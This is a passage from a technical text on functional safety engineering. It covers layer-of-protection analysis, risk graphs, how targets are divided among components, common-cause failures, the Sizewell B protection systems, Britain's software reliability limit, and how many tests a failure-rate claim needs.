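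IEC also uses "hazard rate" for the rate of accidents that happen despite the function. This section follows railway usage, where the term means the rate of the dangerous conditions themselves.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical plants usually have several safeguards against the same accident, and layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a procedure for working out how much protection is still missing. The analyst lists the events that could start the accident and estimates how often each occurs. For each event, the analyst multiplies its frequency by the pfd of every existing safeguard, and by the chance of every other condition that the accident requires, such as ignition or somebody's presence. Adding the results gives the frequency of the accident without the new function, and the rest is one division:

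required pfd = target frequency ÷ frequency without the new function

This is the conversion formula in a different order. The running example has one starting event, at 0.1 per year, and no other safeguard, so the required pfd is again 10^-5. An alarm that prompted an operator to prevent nine accidents in ten would relax the requirement to 10^-4. The analyst adds up all the starting events before dividing, which also prevents the "salami slicing" that ONR warns about, provided the list of events is complete.

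A safeguard's credit is the pfd that an analyst assigns to it. A safeguard earns credit only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold, serves to prevent or limit the accident, works dependably, can be checked regularly, and is independent of the other safeguards. ESS accepts no credit better than 0.1 for an operator who responds to an alarm from the control room. Even that credit requires at least ten minutes between the alarm and the accident, regular practice, and that the operator's own mistake did not start the sequence.

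### A real case: high voltage behind a gate

ESS used LOPA for an area with high-voltage equipment, where a safety function cuts the voltage when somebody opens the access gate. The target was 10^-6 per year for the death of one employee by electric shock. The first issue of the analysis was still under review in February 2018.

The analysts estimated that once a year somebody would try to enter with the voltage on. They gave a credit of 0.1 to a warning light and sign, and a provisional 0.01 to a lock on the gate. Without the new function, somebody would get in 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-3 times a year. Dividing the target by this frequency gives a required pfd of 10^-3, at the strict end of SIL 2. The pfd calculated from component failure rates was 7.7 × 10^-4, so the function passed. The analysts made no deduction for exposure or survival, so they in effect assumed that every such entry is fatal.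 If one shock in ten were fatal, a pfd of 10^-2 would have been enough.

They later replaced the provisional credit for the lock with a calculated 5.3 × 10^-4. Multiplying the credits for the three safeguards gave a shock frequency of 4.1 × 10^-8 per year, about 25 times lower than the target. This is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but the lock and the voltage cut-off use the same two-channel safety controller.

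The document's failure data allow a rough check. Each channel has 3 × 10^-9 undetected dangerous failures per hour, technicians test it every two years, and 5% of failures affect both channels. The average chance that a shared cause has disabled both is 0.05 × 3 × 10^-9 × 8,760, or about 1.3 × 10^-6. With one attempted entry a year and a credit of 0.1 for the warning, this adds 1.3 × 10^-7 shocks per year, three times the document's calculated total. The result is still within the target, but the same controller also switches the warning light. If the light failed along with the controller and nobody heeded the sign, the frequency would be 1.3 × 10^-6, slightly above the target.

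A separate worksheet covers the case where someone switches on the voltage by mistake while a colleague is inside. A key switch protects against this by keeping the voltage off while the key is out. This function works continuously, so the analysts converted the target to 1.1 × 10^-10 per hour. They credited written procedures and an emergency exit with factors of 0.01 and 0.1, which relaxed the requirement to 1.1 × 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour. The key switch function met this requirement with a margin of about 3%.

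The credit for the emergency exit is the weakest part of this result. Opening the exit cuts the voltage, but the person inside will open it only if they know there is a reason to leave. ESS recommends a "high voltage on" warning inside the area to make the exit an effective safeguard. Without the credit for the exit, the requirement would be ten times stricter, and the function would miss it by a factor of almost ten.

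The analysts also compared each starting event separately with the full target of 10^-6, although both could kill the same employee by electric shock. The worksheet for the key switch implies about 9.7 × 10^-7 deaths per year. Adding the 4.1 × 10^-8 from attempted entries gives about 1.0 × 10^-6, which reaches the target even before allowing for the shared controller.

### Risk graphs

A risk graph replaces the multiplication with a few choices. The analyst categorizes the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and how often the function must act. Each choice selects the next branch of a diagram, and the last branch ends at a required SIL. With a risk matrix, the analyst reads the SIL from a table instead.

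Both tools are based on the conversion formula written in logarithms, which turn multiplication and division into addition and subtraction. In the running example, the target is 10^-6 and the demand rate is 10^-1, so the exponent of the required pfd is -6 - (-1) = -5. Including a 0.1 chance of death subtracts another -1, which gives -4. A designer can therefore give each category a score and read the requirement from the sum.

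The main attraction of a risk graph is that a team can use it in a meeting without precise data, but its categories are coarse. If one category covers every exposure from 0.1 to 1 and the graph treats them all as 1, a worker with an exposure of 0.1 gets a requirement ten times stricter than the formula would give. Rounding three parameters this much in the same direction could change the requirement by a factor of a thousand, or three SILs. Graphs that use middle values are less cautious, because their errors can also make the requirement too loose.

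The tolerable risk in a risk graph is also hard to see. It determines the SIL at the end of each branch, so a company that adopts someone else's graph also adopts its tolerable risk. IEC shows how to work backwards from common graphs and matrices to the tolerable risk built into them. It accepts that people may have good reasons to depart from the quantitative logic, but a user can judge those reasons only after finding out what the graph assumes.

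### Errors of calibration

The procedures above are simple, and many of the mistakes are in the target itself. Stanley and colleagues, risk consultants to the process industries, found that companies with similar plants sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude. Much of the error comes from confusing limits on individual risk with limits on societal risk.

An individual risk limit protects each worker separately, so it doesn't depend on how many people are in danger. If the limit is 10^-5 per year, it stays at 10^-5 when an accident threatens ten workers. Some analysts mistakenly divide it by ten and require 10^-6. The number of deaths matters for a societal limit, which the analyst has to check as well.

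Another mistake is to compare the frequency of any death with the limit for one person. Suppose that six operators take equal turns at the post in the running example, and that the accident kills whoever is on duty. Each operator then bears a sixth of the risk. A limit of 10^-6 per year for each operator would allow an accident frequency of 6 × 10^-6 per year, and the required pfd would be 6 × 10^-5. An analyst who overlooks the rota and requires 10^-5 makes the requirement six times stricter than necessary. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and multiply the accident frequency by one operator's share of the shifts when applying a societal target. That target counts a death regardless of who dies, so the resulting protection would be six times too weak.

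Finding the person most at risk can also take care. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six of 30 operators and four of the site's eight maintenance technicians. In that accident, an operator has a 20% chance of dying and a technician has a 50% chance. For this accident, the individual limit therefore has to protect the technicians. Operators may still have the higher total risk if they face more hazards elsewhere on the site.

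The consultants propose separate targets for a single accident scenario to keep the two kinds of risk apart. They set the target at the middle of the tolerable region, on a logarithmic scale, for existing sites and at the boundary of the broadly acceptable region for new ones.

| What the target limits, per year | Existing site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| An accident that kills one person, whoever it is | 10^-4 | 10^-5 |
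| An accident that kills ten people | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |
| One particular worker's risk of death | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |

The first row starts from the British criterion of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident with 50 deaths. Extending this along the gentler slope to a single death gives 10^-2 per year. HSE guidance puts the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower, at 10^-4, so the middle of the region is 10^-3. Dividing the middle and the lower boundary by ten, to allow for other accidents on the site, gives 10^-4 and 10^-5.

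The last row is less consistent. For existing sites, the consultants lower the ceiling from 10^-3 to 10^-4 to allow for the worker's other hazards, then take the midpoint between 10^-4 and 10^-6. For new sites, they use the lower boundary of 10^-6 without reducing it for other hazards. Ten scenarios that each just met this target would give a worker a total risk of 10^-5, which is a hundred times below the 10^-3 ceiling but ten times the boundary for broadly acceptable risk.

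A wrong target can lead to too much protection or too little. Stanley and colleagues have seen analyses that required a SIL 3 system for low-severity events because an incorrect target was combined with mistakes in the LOPA. They have also seen several errors happen to cancel out, so that correcting them barely changed the result. An engineer who checks only whether the final SIL looks plausible would miss these errors, and they might not cancel in the next analysis.

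### When a function replaces a driver

All these procedures assume that somebody knows what the existing safeguards are and how well they work. Replacing a person with a machine makes the safeguards harder to identify and assess, because people often provide protection that nobody has written down as a function. A train driver watches the line for obstacles, and may also notice when other equipment has gone wrong.

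Suppose analysts set the target for a signalling function assuming that the driver would catch nine in ten of its dangerous failures. If the railway then removes the driver, the accident rate from that function rises tenfold unless the new equipment catches the same share. ATO-RISK, a research project on automated trains commissioned by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, therefore called for analysts to find such assumptions and turn them into requirements for the automated functions.

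Technical safeguards can remain, though their value may change. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, estimates how effective safeguards designed for manually driven trains are in automated operation. For instance, automatic train protection is an independent system that prevents a train from going too fast. If the automated driver sets the speed too high, this system can correct it, so the automated function can have a lower SIL. But it doesn't help when there is a tree on the line and the train is within its speed limit.

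The target for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, at most 10^-7 false "no obstacle" reports per hour, is justified by severity, on the argument that a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* takes this figure, and with it SIL 3, from the discussion in *Risk And Safety Analysis Of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation* (Rangra, Sallak and colleagues, 2018). That earlier paper analysed example functions for highly automated trains to find out what makes their safety targets difficult to set.

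According to the same study, ATO-RISK also concluded that obstacle detection would need at most SIL 3, and described conditions in which a lower level might be enough. The project planned to classify each accident by type, assess the remaining barriers, and read the tolerable rate from a risk matrix. It chose this method because Germany had too little data for a fully quantitative analysis. The resulting requirement applies to the function regardless of the technology, so a neural network has to meet the same rate as a set of relays.

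The severity argument is consistent with the 2015 EU regulation, which also allows 10^-7 where an accident would typically affect very few people. The argument is strongest for obstacles such as a fallen branch, which mainly endanger people on board, because a fully driverless freight train has no crew. It is weaker when the obstacle contains people, such as a bus stuck on a level crossing, which holds the same number of passengers whichever kind of train is approaching. The rate of 10^-7 is therefore easier to defend on lines without level crossings, or where other equipment keeps the crossings clear.

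The argument also does not establish how the detector would compare with a driver. The study assumes that an obstacle, or a condition that degrades the sensor data, such as dense fog, occurs twice in 24 hours. To meet the target of 10^-7 hazards per hour, the system could mishandle only about one such event in 830,000. If these events occurred once in a thousand hours, it could mishandle one in 10,000 and still meet the target.

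A driver who faced two events a day and missed one in a thousand would produce the hazard about 8 × 10^-5 times per hour, more than 800 times the target. That miss rate is an illustration, because good evidence on the real rate is scarce. ATO-RISK left human perception to a parallel project. Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, surveyed train drivers in Serbia about which obstacles matter and how drivers react to them. They combined the answers with accident statistics to propose criteria for certifying detectors. Such a survey can help rank obstacles by danger, but it cannot measure the miss rate, because drivers cannot report obstacles they never noticed.

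Collision records do not provide the miss rate either. A freight train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 1.1 kilometres to stop, so a driver who sees a person 300 metres ahead will probably still hit them, despite not having missed them as an obstacle. A driver may also overlook a branch that the train pushes aside without damage, and no record will show the miss. To measure the rate, researchers would need to know about every obstacle that a driver could have seen in time, including those that caused no accident.

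This gap matters most under a criterion such as France's "globally at least as good", which requires a comparison with the existing system. If drivers miss one obstacle in a hundred, a detector that falls well short of a target of 10^-7 per hour could still make the railway safer. Without a measured rate for drivers, a railway can show that a detector meets its target, but not how much safety it would gain or lose by switching.

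## How a target is divided among functions and components

A pfd of 10^-5 applies to a whole protective function, from the sensor that detects a fault to the valve that shuts off the flow. Different companies often supply these parts, and each company needs its own target. Engineers divide the overall target among the parts using only addition and multiplication. The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently, which is often the hardest claim in the calculation to support.

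### Fault-tree arithmetic

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as "the flow continues after a demand", back to the component failures that could cause it. The branches meet at OR gates, where any one of the failures below is enough to cause the event above, and AND gates, where all of them have to happen.

Probabilities add at an OR gate. Suppose the primary protection system in the running example needs a sensor, a logic unit and a valve, with pfds of 4 × 10^-4, 10^-4 and 5 × 10^-4. The system fails if any one of them fails, so its pfd is about 10^-3. The exact figure is 0.03% lower, because the sum double-counts demands on which two parts fail. Rates of dangerous failure add in the same way.

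At an AND gate, the probabilities of independent failures multiply. With one demand in ten years, the running example requires a pfd of 10^-5. An engineer can meet this requirement with a primary system at 10^-3 and a separate secondary system at 10^-2, since the accident then requires both to fail:

10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5

A single system would have to reach SIL 4, but when the target is split between a primary and a secondary system, the primary needs only SIL 2 and the secondary SIL 1.

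An analyst cannot simply multiply two hourly failure rates at an AND gate, because the result is a number per hour squared, which is not a frequency. For both failures to be present at once, the second must happen before the first is repaired. ONR therefore multiplies the frequency of each event by the probability that the other has already occurred, and adds the two products. If two cooling pumps each fail once in ten years and each repair takes 0.01 years, or about four days, each pump is out of action 0.1% of the time. The plant then loses both pumps 2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 2 × 10^-4 times a year, or once in 5,000 years.

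Multiplying the pfds of two systems is invalid if they share a part. Suppose the primary and secondary systems both act by closing the same valve, which has a pfd of 5 × 10^-4. Each system can still meet its own figure, but both fail when the valve sticks. The combined pfd is slightly more than 5 × 10^-4, just over 50 times the target. To find such cases, analysts list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event at the top of the fault tree. The valve's failure is a cut set on its own, which is easy to miss if two teams analyse the systems separately and somebody multiplies their results.

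### Dividing a rate between train and track

Railways provide an example of dividing a target by addition. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or too far. Its safety specification, Subset-091, defines the core hazard as the train exceeding the safe speed or distance supplied to ETCS, and allows this at most 2 × 10^-9 times per hour for each train. A dangerous failure in either the onboard or the trackside equipment is enough to cause the hazard, so their rates add, and the specification allows each 10^-9 per hour.

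A third of each side's share then goes to covering corrupted messages between train and track. This leaves about 0.67 × 10^-9 per hour each for transmission, the other on-board equipment, and the other trackside equipment. Equal shares allow a railway to buy trains from one company and trackside equipment from another without either company having to know the other's design. They don't imply that the parts are equally dangerous.

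The trackside share covers all the ETCS equipment that a train passes in an hour. If a train passed 50 devices an hour, each could contribute only a fiftieth of the share. The core hazard excludes errors in the information that ETCS receives. If the signalling system wrongly reports that a track is clear, ETCS will allow the train to enter it, and the failure counts against the signalling system's own target.

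### Hardware targets for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes its hardware figures from a table instead of dividing a limit on risk. As in a risk graph, a manufacturer grades each hazard by severity, exposure and how easily the driver could avoid it. These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The ASIL determines the following targets for random hardware failures.

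| ASIL | Failures per hour that violate the safety goal | Share of the failure rate that cannot cause the violation alone | Share of those remaining failures that do not stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | below 10^-8 | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| C | below 10^-7 | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| B (recommended only) | below 10^-7 | at least 90% | at least 60% |

A safety goal is a top-level requirement such as "the car must not brake hard without cause". A manufacturer cannot rely on very reliable parts alone to meet the hourly figure, because the two percentages also require monitoring that catches failures.

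The hourly limit applies to each safety goal separately. For a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, a limit of 10^-8 per hour allows about four violations a year of each ASIL D goal. The standard does not require the manufacturer to add up the rates for all the goals or to compare the total with an individual's yearly risk of death.

ISO 26262 also lets a manufacturer split a requirement between two elements. Two sufficiently independent elements developed to level B can together satisfy a level D requirement. This relaxes the development methods for each element, but the hardware targets for the pair stay at level D.

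The table contains no failure rate for software, because software faults are systematic and ISO 26262 controls systematic faults through development methods. If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian while all its hardware works correctly, that failure therefore does not count toward the 10^-8 target.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

Two identical channels with a pfd of 10^-3 each would have a combined pfd of 10^-6 if they failed independently, which is ten times better than the 10^-5 required in the running example. But identical channels often fail together, so the pair may miss the target. A technician may miscalibrate both on the same afternoon, or both may contain a relay from the same bad batch.

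The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause which also disables the other channel. If p is the pfd of one channel, the pfd of the pair is:

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)^2

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With p = 10^-3 and β = 5%, the terms are 5 × 10^-5 and 9 × 10^-7. The pair has a pfd of about 5 × 10^-5, which is five times the target.

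Adding more identical channels would not solve this problem, because in this simple model a third channel almost eliminates the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The designer could instead improve each channel to 2 × 10^-4 or reduce β to about 0.9%.

Whether the pair passes depends on β, which is hard to measure because common cause failures of good equipment are rare. Under IEC 61508's scoring scheme, an assessor awards points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The total determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. An assessor who chose 1% for the pair above would calculate a pfd of 1.1 × 10^-5, close enough to the target that the assessor could be tempted to revise the points.

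The second term is also slightly optimistic if technicians test both channels on the same day, because both are then most likely to contain a hidden fault just before the next test. Averaged over the interval, the chance that both have failed separately is a third higher than the square of the average pfd. Testing the channels half an interval apart makes it a sixth lower than the square. ONR also favours staggered tests because they let technicians find a shared failure sooner.

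Identical software is the extreme case of common-cause failure. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains that redundant copies of a program contain the same faults and may all receive the same input values, so they can fail on the same demand. The β for such faults is close to 100%. If software faults accounted for a fifth of each channel's pfd of 10^-3, they would contribute 2 × 10^-4 to the pair's pfd, which is 20 times the target.

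### Sizewell B

The case for protecting Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor, depended on two different systems backing each other up, a primary system that uses computers and a secondary one that does not. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, describe each system as having four redundant channels, two of which must signal for action before the system acts.

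Sizewell B's designers worked towards a whole-plant limit under which uncontrolled releases of radioactivity had to occur less than 10^-6 times a year, where "uncontrolled" meant a dose above 100 millisieverts at the site fence (Hudson, 2024, *A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA*). For the two protection systems together, ONR gives a requirement of 10^-7 failures per demand, "typically" made up of 10^-3 for the primary system and 10^-4 for the secondary.

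*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the same two figures. It is the report of a study group on nuclear safety that included an engineer from the station's owner, Nuclear Electric. Some accounts put the primary's target at 10^-4 instead. That number probably comes from a 1991 judgement by the nuclear regulator, then the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, about the best claim it could accept for such software. A requirement of 10^-3 is compatible with a limit of 10^-4, and the study group wanted the evidence for a system to aim beyond the minimum the plant needed.

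The simple backup therefore had a requirement ten times stricter than the sophisticated system in front of it, although it covered only the more frequent faults. This arrangement can still result in frequent and rare faults causing accidents at the same rate. A fault that occurs once a year and that both systems protect against leads to an accident 1 × 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 times a year. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years and that only the primary protects against leads to an accident 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7 times a year.

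Common-cause failures were a greater concern than random ones. If each of four channels had a pfd of 10^-2 and they failed independently, the three or more failures needed to defeat the vote would occur together on only about 4 × 10^-6 of demands. Common-cause failures with a β of 5% would add 5 × 10^-4, more than a hundred times as much. These channel figures are only illustrative, but Daly and Orme (1992) reached the same conclusion for the real systems in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*. The failure rates that analysts had assigned to common causes, rather than the calculated random failure rates, limited the reliability they could claim.

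Causes of failure shared by the two systems matter even more. If one in a thousand of the primary's failures came from a cause that also disabled the secondary, both would fail on at least 10^-6 of demands, ten times the requirement. No test could rule out a connection that weak, so the justification relied on the secondary being a simple hardware system, with no software that could share a fault with the primary's.

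Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that the regulator would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. Littlewood and colleagues put the program at about 100,000 lines of code, plus roughly the same amount of configuration data. Part of the complexity came from a decision to make the design configurable for future power stations, which made the software harder to analyse.

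Protection was also only one part of the plant's total. When analysts added up all the accident sequences, the frequency of uncontrolled releases exceeded the 10^-6 limit. Hudson reports that the operator responded by adding the containment building's fire sprays to its severe-accident procedures. This brought the frequency of smaller releases, up to 1,000 millisieverts, below the target. The frequency of larger releases stayed slightly above it, so the operator had to argue that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

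### The British limit for computer-based systems

ONR still applies the 1991 figure, a pfd of 10^-4, as the best that anybody can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. It expects developers who claim this figure to use SIL 4 methods, and allows that future advances in software engineering could support a lower one. Without a robust justification, the claimed pfd should be no better than 0.3, or roughly one failure in three demands.

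One reason for the limit is that a program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Littlewood and colleagues consider a system with 50 sensors, each giving one of 100 values. It has 100^50 possible inputs, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10^92 years. Testers can therefore only sample the inputs, and they need about 46,000 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no more than 10^-4.

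Testers also cannot safely assume that a program will handle an untested input the way it handles similar ones. A steel beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, but a program can work at one value and fail at the next. The regulator decided in 1991 that no one could practicably demonstrate 10^-5 with the techniques of the time. Mathematical proof of correctness might have helped, but it was not yet mature enough for industrial use. A proof also shows only that a program matches its specification, and many serious faults are in the specification.

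Companies have objected that their systems are much better than the limit implies, and the study group acknowledged that some aircraft software had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. ONR replies that the limit restricts how much a plant may rely on a system and isn't an estimate of how often such systems fail. It wants plants to rely on a system less than its reliability would allow, by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. Even if 99 out of 100 similar systems are excellent, the plant has to be safe with the hundredth. A plant can rely more on a simple relay circuit because engineers know how it fails and can test it fully.

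This argument is persuasive for complex programs but less so for very simple ones. ONR describes a temperature trip that reads an input, compares it with a stored value and sets an output, and says this program is hardly complex. A uniform limit would apply equally to it and to a program with 100,000 lines of code. However, designers rarely use a computer for only one such comparison, and ONR expects much greater difficulty once several functions share a processor.

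The British nuclear limit also applies to systems that work continuously, at 10^-4 dangerous failures per year, or about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour. This is roughly ten times looser than the 10^-9 per hour that ETCS allows for on-board equipment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the nuclear limit covers failures from software faults, whereas a railway supplier calculates a rate only for random failures. Aviation has treated design errors much as rail does. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the American aircraft industry justified its 10^-9 for design errors by good engineering and process, and calculated a rate only afterwards from the record of a large fleet.

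More recent research has not produced a better way to calculate the figure in advance. A review for ONR, which included a workshop in May 2022, concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. The 1998 study group had already advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and their recommendations hard to validate.

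### Stacking small credits

A company could try to avoid the limit by claiming a small risk reduction from each of many systems. Most plants have ordinary control computers that might correct a fault before the protection has to act. Suppose an analyst in the running example credits three of these computers, none of them built as a safety system, with a pfd of 0.1 each. The demand frequency then falls from 0.1 to 10^-4 per year, and the required pfd of the protection relaxes by a factor of a thousand, from 10^-5 to 10^-2.

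ONR warns inspectors about this because the control computers may share software faults that are hard to find. The reduced demand frequency can also lead the company to put the protection in a lower safety class and develop it less rigorously. ONR therefore limits the credit for all such systems in one fault sequence to about 0.1 in total. In the example, the protection would still have to reach 10^-4.

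When a plant relies on several weak safeguards, they also tend to deteriorate unnoticed. ONR expects a company that relies on many low-integrity systems to guarantee that it won't knowingly leave any out of service when a demand could occur. It also expects measures to keep staff aware of each system's importance throughout the plant's life, since one system among many is easy to overlook.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

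Because copies of a program share its faults, one possible solution is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification without collaborating, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

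Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the average failure probability was about 7 × 10^-4 per input. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 inputs with multiple failures.

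Some programmers independently made the same mistake. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programs had unrelated faults that affected the same difficult inputs.

Critics objected that the programmers were students, that the acceptance test was short, and that professional teams with a stricter process would have removed many of the shared faults. These are good reasons not to apply the factor of ten to a reactor. But the experiment still showed that separate development does not guarantee independence, so a company that wants to multiply two pfds would need evidence that its own programs are different.

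A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation of why separate development is not enough. Some demands are harder than others, and every team is more likely to make a mistake on the hard ones. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3. The chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4, which is a hundred times the 10^-6 that multiplying their pfds would give. In general:

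chance that both fail = (average pfd)^2 + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally hard, so two teams working in the same way can never be expected to produce versions that fail together less often than independent ones would. Two neural networks that tend to fail on the same images would present the same problem. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that teams using deliberately different methods could in principle do better than independence, if the demands that were hard for one team were easy for the other. An assessor would still need to show that this had happened.

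### What diversity allows an engineer to claim

Using different programs helps even when their failures are correlated. Knight and Leveson calculated that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote would on average fail about 19 times less often than a single program. Citing their experiment, Littlewood and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that diverse software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. In the running example, two separately written programs at 10^-3 each would then support a claim of about 10^-4, which is ten times the target. Multiplying the two figures would instead give 10^-6.

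How much difference is enough is also a matter of judgement. ONR expects a company that claims very high reliability from diverse software to use different designs, programming languages, support tools and staff, and reduces the claim wherever the two developments have something in common. It lists a 2013 paper by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo among the key research on combining such claims. They start from an assessor's degree of belief that two systems are at least as good as independent. A simple calculation shows how much the remaining doubt matters. Take two systems with pfds of 10^-3 and 10^-4, and an assessor who is 99% sure that they do no worse than independence. In the worst case, the other 1% means that the better system fails only when the other one also fails, so the pair's pfd is:

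0.99 × 10^-7 + 0.01 × 10^-4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-6

The doubt contributes ten times as much as the product of the two pfds. To keep its contribution below 10^-7, the assessor would have to be 99.9% sure.

A very simple second system allows a different argument. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that an assessor can multiply the first system's pfd by the probability that the second contains any design fault. This works because a system without faults cannot fail on the hard demands either. An assessor might reasonably believe that a small circuit used as a hardware backup is free of design faults, but could hardly believe it of 100,000 lines of code. The argument still requires a lot of confidence at the level of Sizewell B, because supporting 10^-7 with a primary system at 10^-3 would require the chance of a design fault in the secondary to be at most one in 10,000, before counting random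 failures.

ONR regards the independence of two complex computer systems as "an open question" despite the research. Where a plant needs better than 10^-4 against a large release, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware. It may accept two diverse computer systems as a special case, after a detailed examination of everything that could make them fail together. Designers of newer reactors still use hardware for the backup. For the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, ONR found that a hardware-based platform for the secondary protection system provided adequate diversity.

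## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The calculation that gives 46,000 failure-free demands for a pfd of 10^-4 works for any other target. A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, so a laboratory can run enough tests for moderate targets but not for the strictest ones.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a function has a pfd of p and that testers put n independent demands to it. The function handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, so it handles all n correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the pfd is no worse than p, the testers need enough demands that a function exactly at p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

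n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A function with a higher pfd would pass less often, so the claim covers those functions too. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the number of failure-free tests needed is about 4.6 ÷ p for 99% confidence, 3.0 ÷ p for 95% and 0.7 ÷ p for 50%.

If a function works continuously and fails dangerously at a constant hourly rate r, its chance of running T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−rT). The required test hours are therefore the same constants divided by r.

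| Claim | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfd of 10^-3 | 690 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| pfd of 10^-4 | 6,900 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| pfd of 10^-5 | 69,000 demands | 300,000 demands | 460,000 demands |
| 10^-7 per hour | 6.9 × 10^6 hours | 3.0 × 10^7 hours | 4.6 × 10^7 hours |
| 10^-9 per hour | 6.9 × 10^8 hours | 3.0 × 10^9 hours | 4.6 × 10^9 hours |

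In its guide to computer-based systems, ONR expects about 46,000 tests, for 99% confidence, when a company relies on testing to justify a pfd of 10^-4. About 7,000 tests, for 50% confidence, may be enough when analysts only want a best estimate for a risk model of the whole plant. Passing 7,000 tests is a weak basis for accepting a system, because a system with a pfd of exactly 10^-4 would pass them all about half the time.

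In the running example, with one demand in ten years, the accident limit of 10^-6 per year requires a pfd of 10^-5. Demonstrating this at 99% confidence takes 460,000 tests. They would take about 320 days at one test per minute, or 26 years on one test rig if each test had to reproduce half an hour of plant behaviour in real time. With one demand in a hundred years, the required pfd would be 10^-4, and a tenth as many tests would be enough.

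If the limit of 10^-6 per year instead applies to dangerous failures of a function that works continuously, the rule calls for 4.6 million years of operation without a failure. This is the same amount of experience as in the first version of the example, since a plant with one demand every ten years would take 4.6 million years to produce 460,000 demands. But testers can skip the quiet years between demands on a protection function, while a continuous function has no idle time to skip.

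Dividing a target of 10^-5 between two systems greatly reduces the testing needed if they fail independently. A primary system at 10^-3 needs about 4,600 tests, and a secondary at 10^-2 needs about 460. Demonstrating the combined 10^-5 by testing alone, without assuming independence, would take about 460,000 tests of the pair.

### What one failure costs

A test plan can allow for a failure, but it then needs more demands. The chance of at most one failure in n demands is (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). For a pfd of 10^-4, this chance falls to 1% at about 66,000 demands, which is 44% more than the zero-failure plan requires. Allowing two failures raises the number to about 84,000.

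The supplier should choose the test plan before testing starts. Suppose a supplier plans 46,000 demands, sees one failure, and only then adds another 20,000. A system with a pfd of 10^-4 now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 1% to 1.6%.

For software, that loss of confidence is minor compared with the effect of repairing the fault. Developers normally correct a fault once they know about it, and the corrected program is a different program from the one that passed the earlier tests. The correction can also introduce a worse fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the only way to become confident that it has not is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. In the running example, a failure on the last of the 460,000 demands could therefore force the testers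 to start again.

A system that beats its target can easily fail such a test. One with a pfd of 10^-5, ten times better than a 10^-4 target, has only a 63% chance of completing 46,000 demands without a failure. A supplier who wants a 95% chance of passing has to build a system about 90 times better than the target.

### What makes the tests count

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the demands the function will meet in service. Suppose that one real demand in 50 arrives while a sensor is out for maintenance, and that the function fails on 5% of those demands and no others. Its pfd is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 10^-3. If the testers include that situation only once in 5,000 tests, the function will fail on only 10^-5 of the tests. It then has a 63% chance of passing a test campaign for a pfd of 10^-4, although its real pfd is ten times higher.

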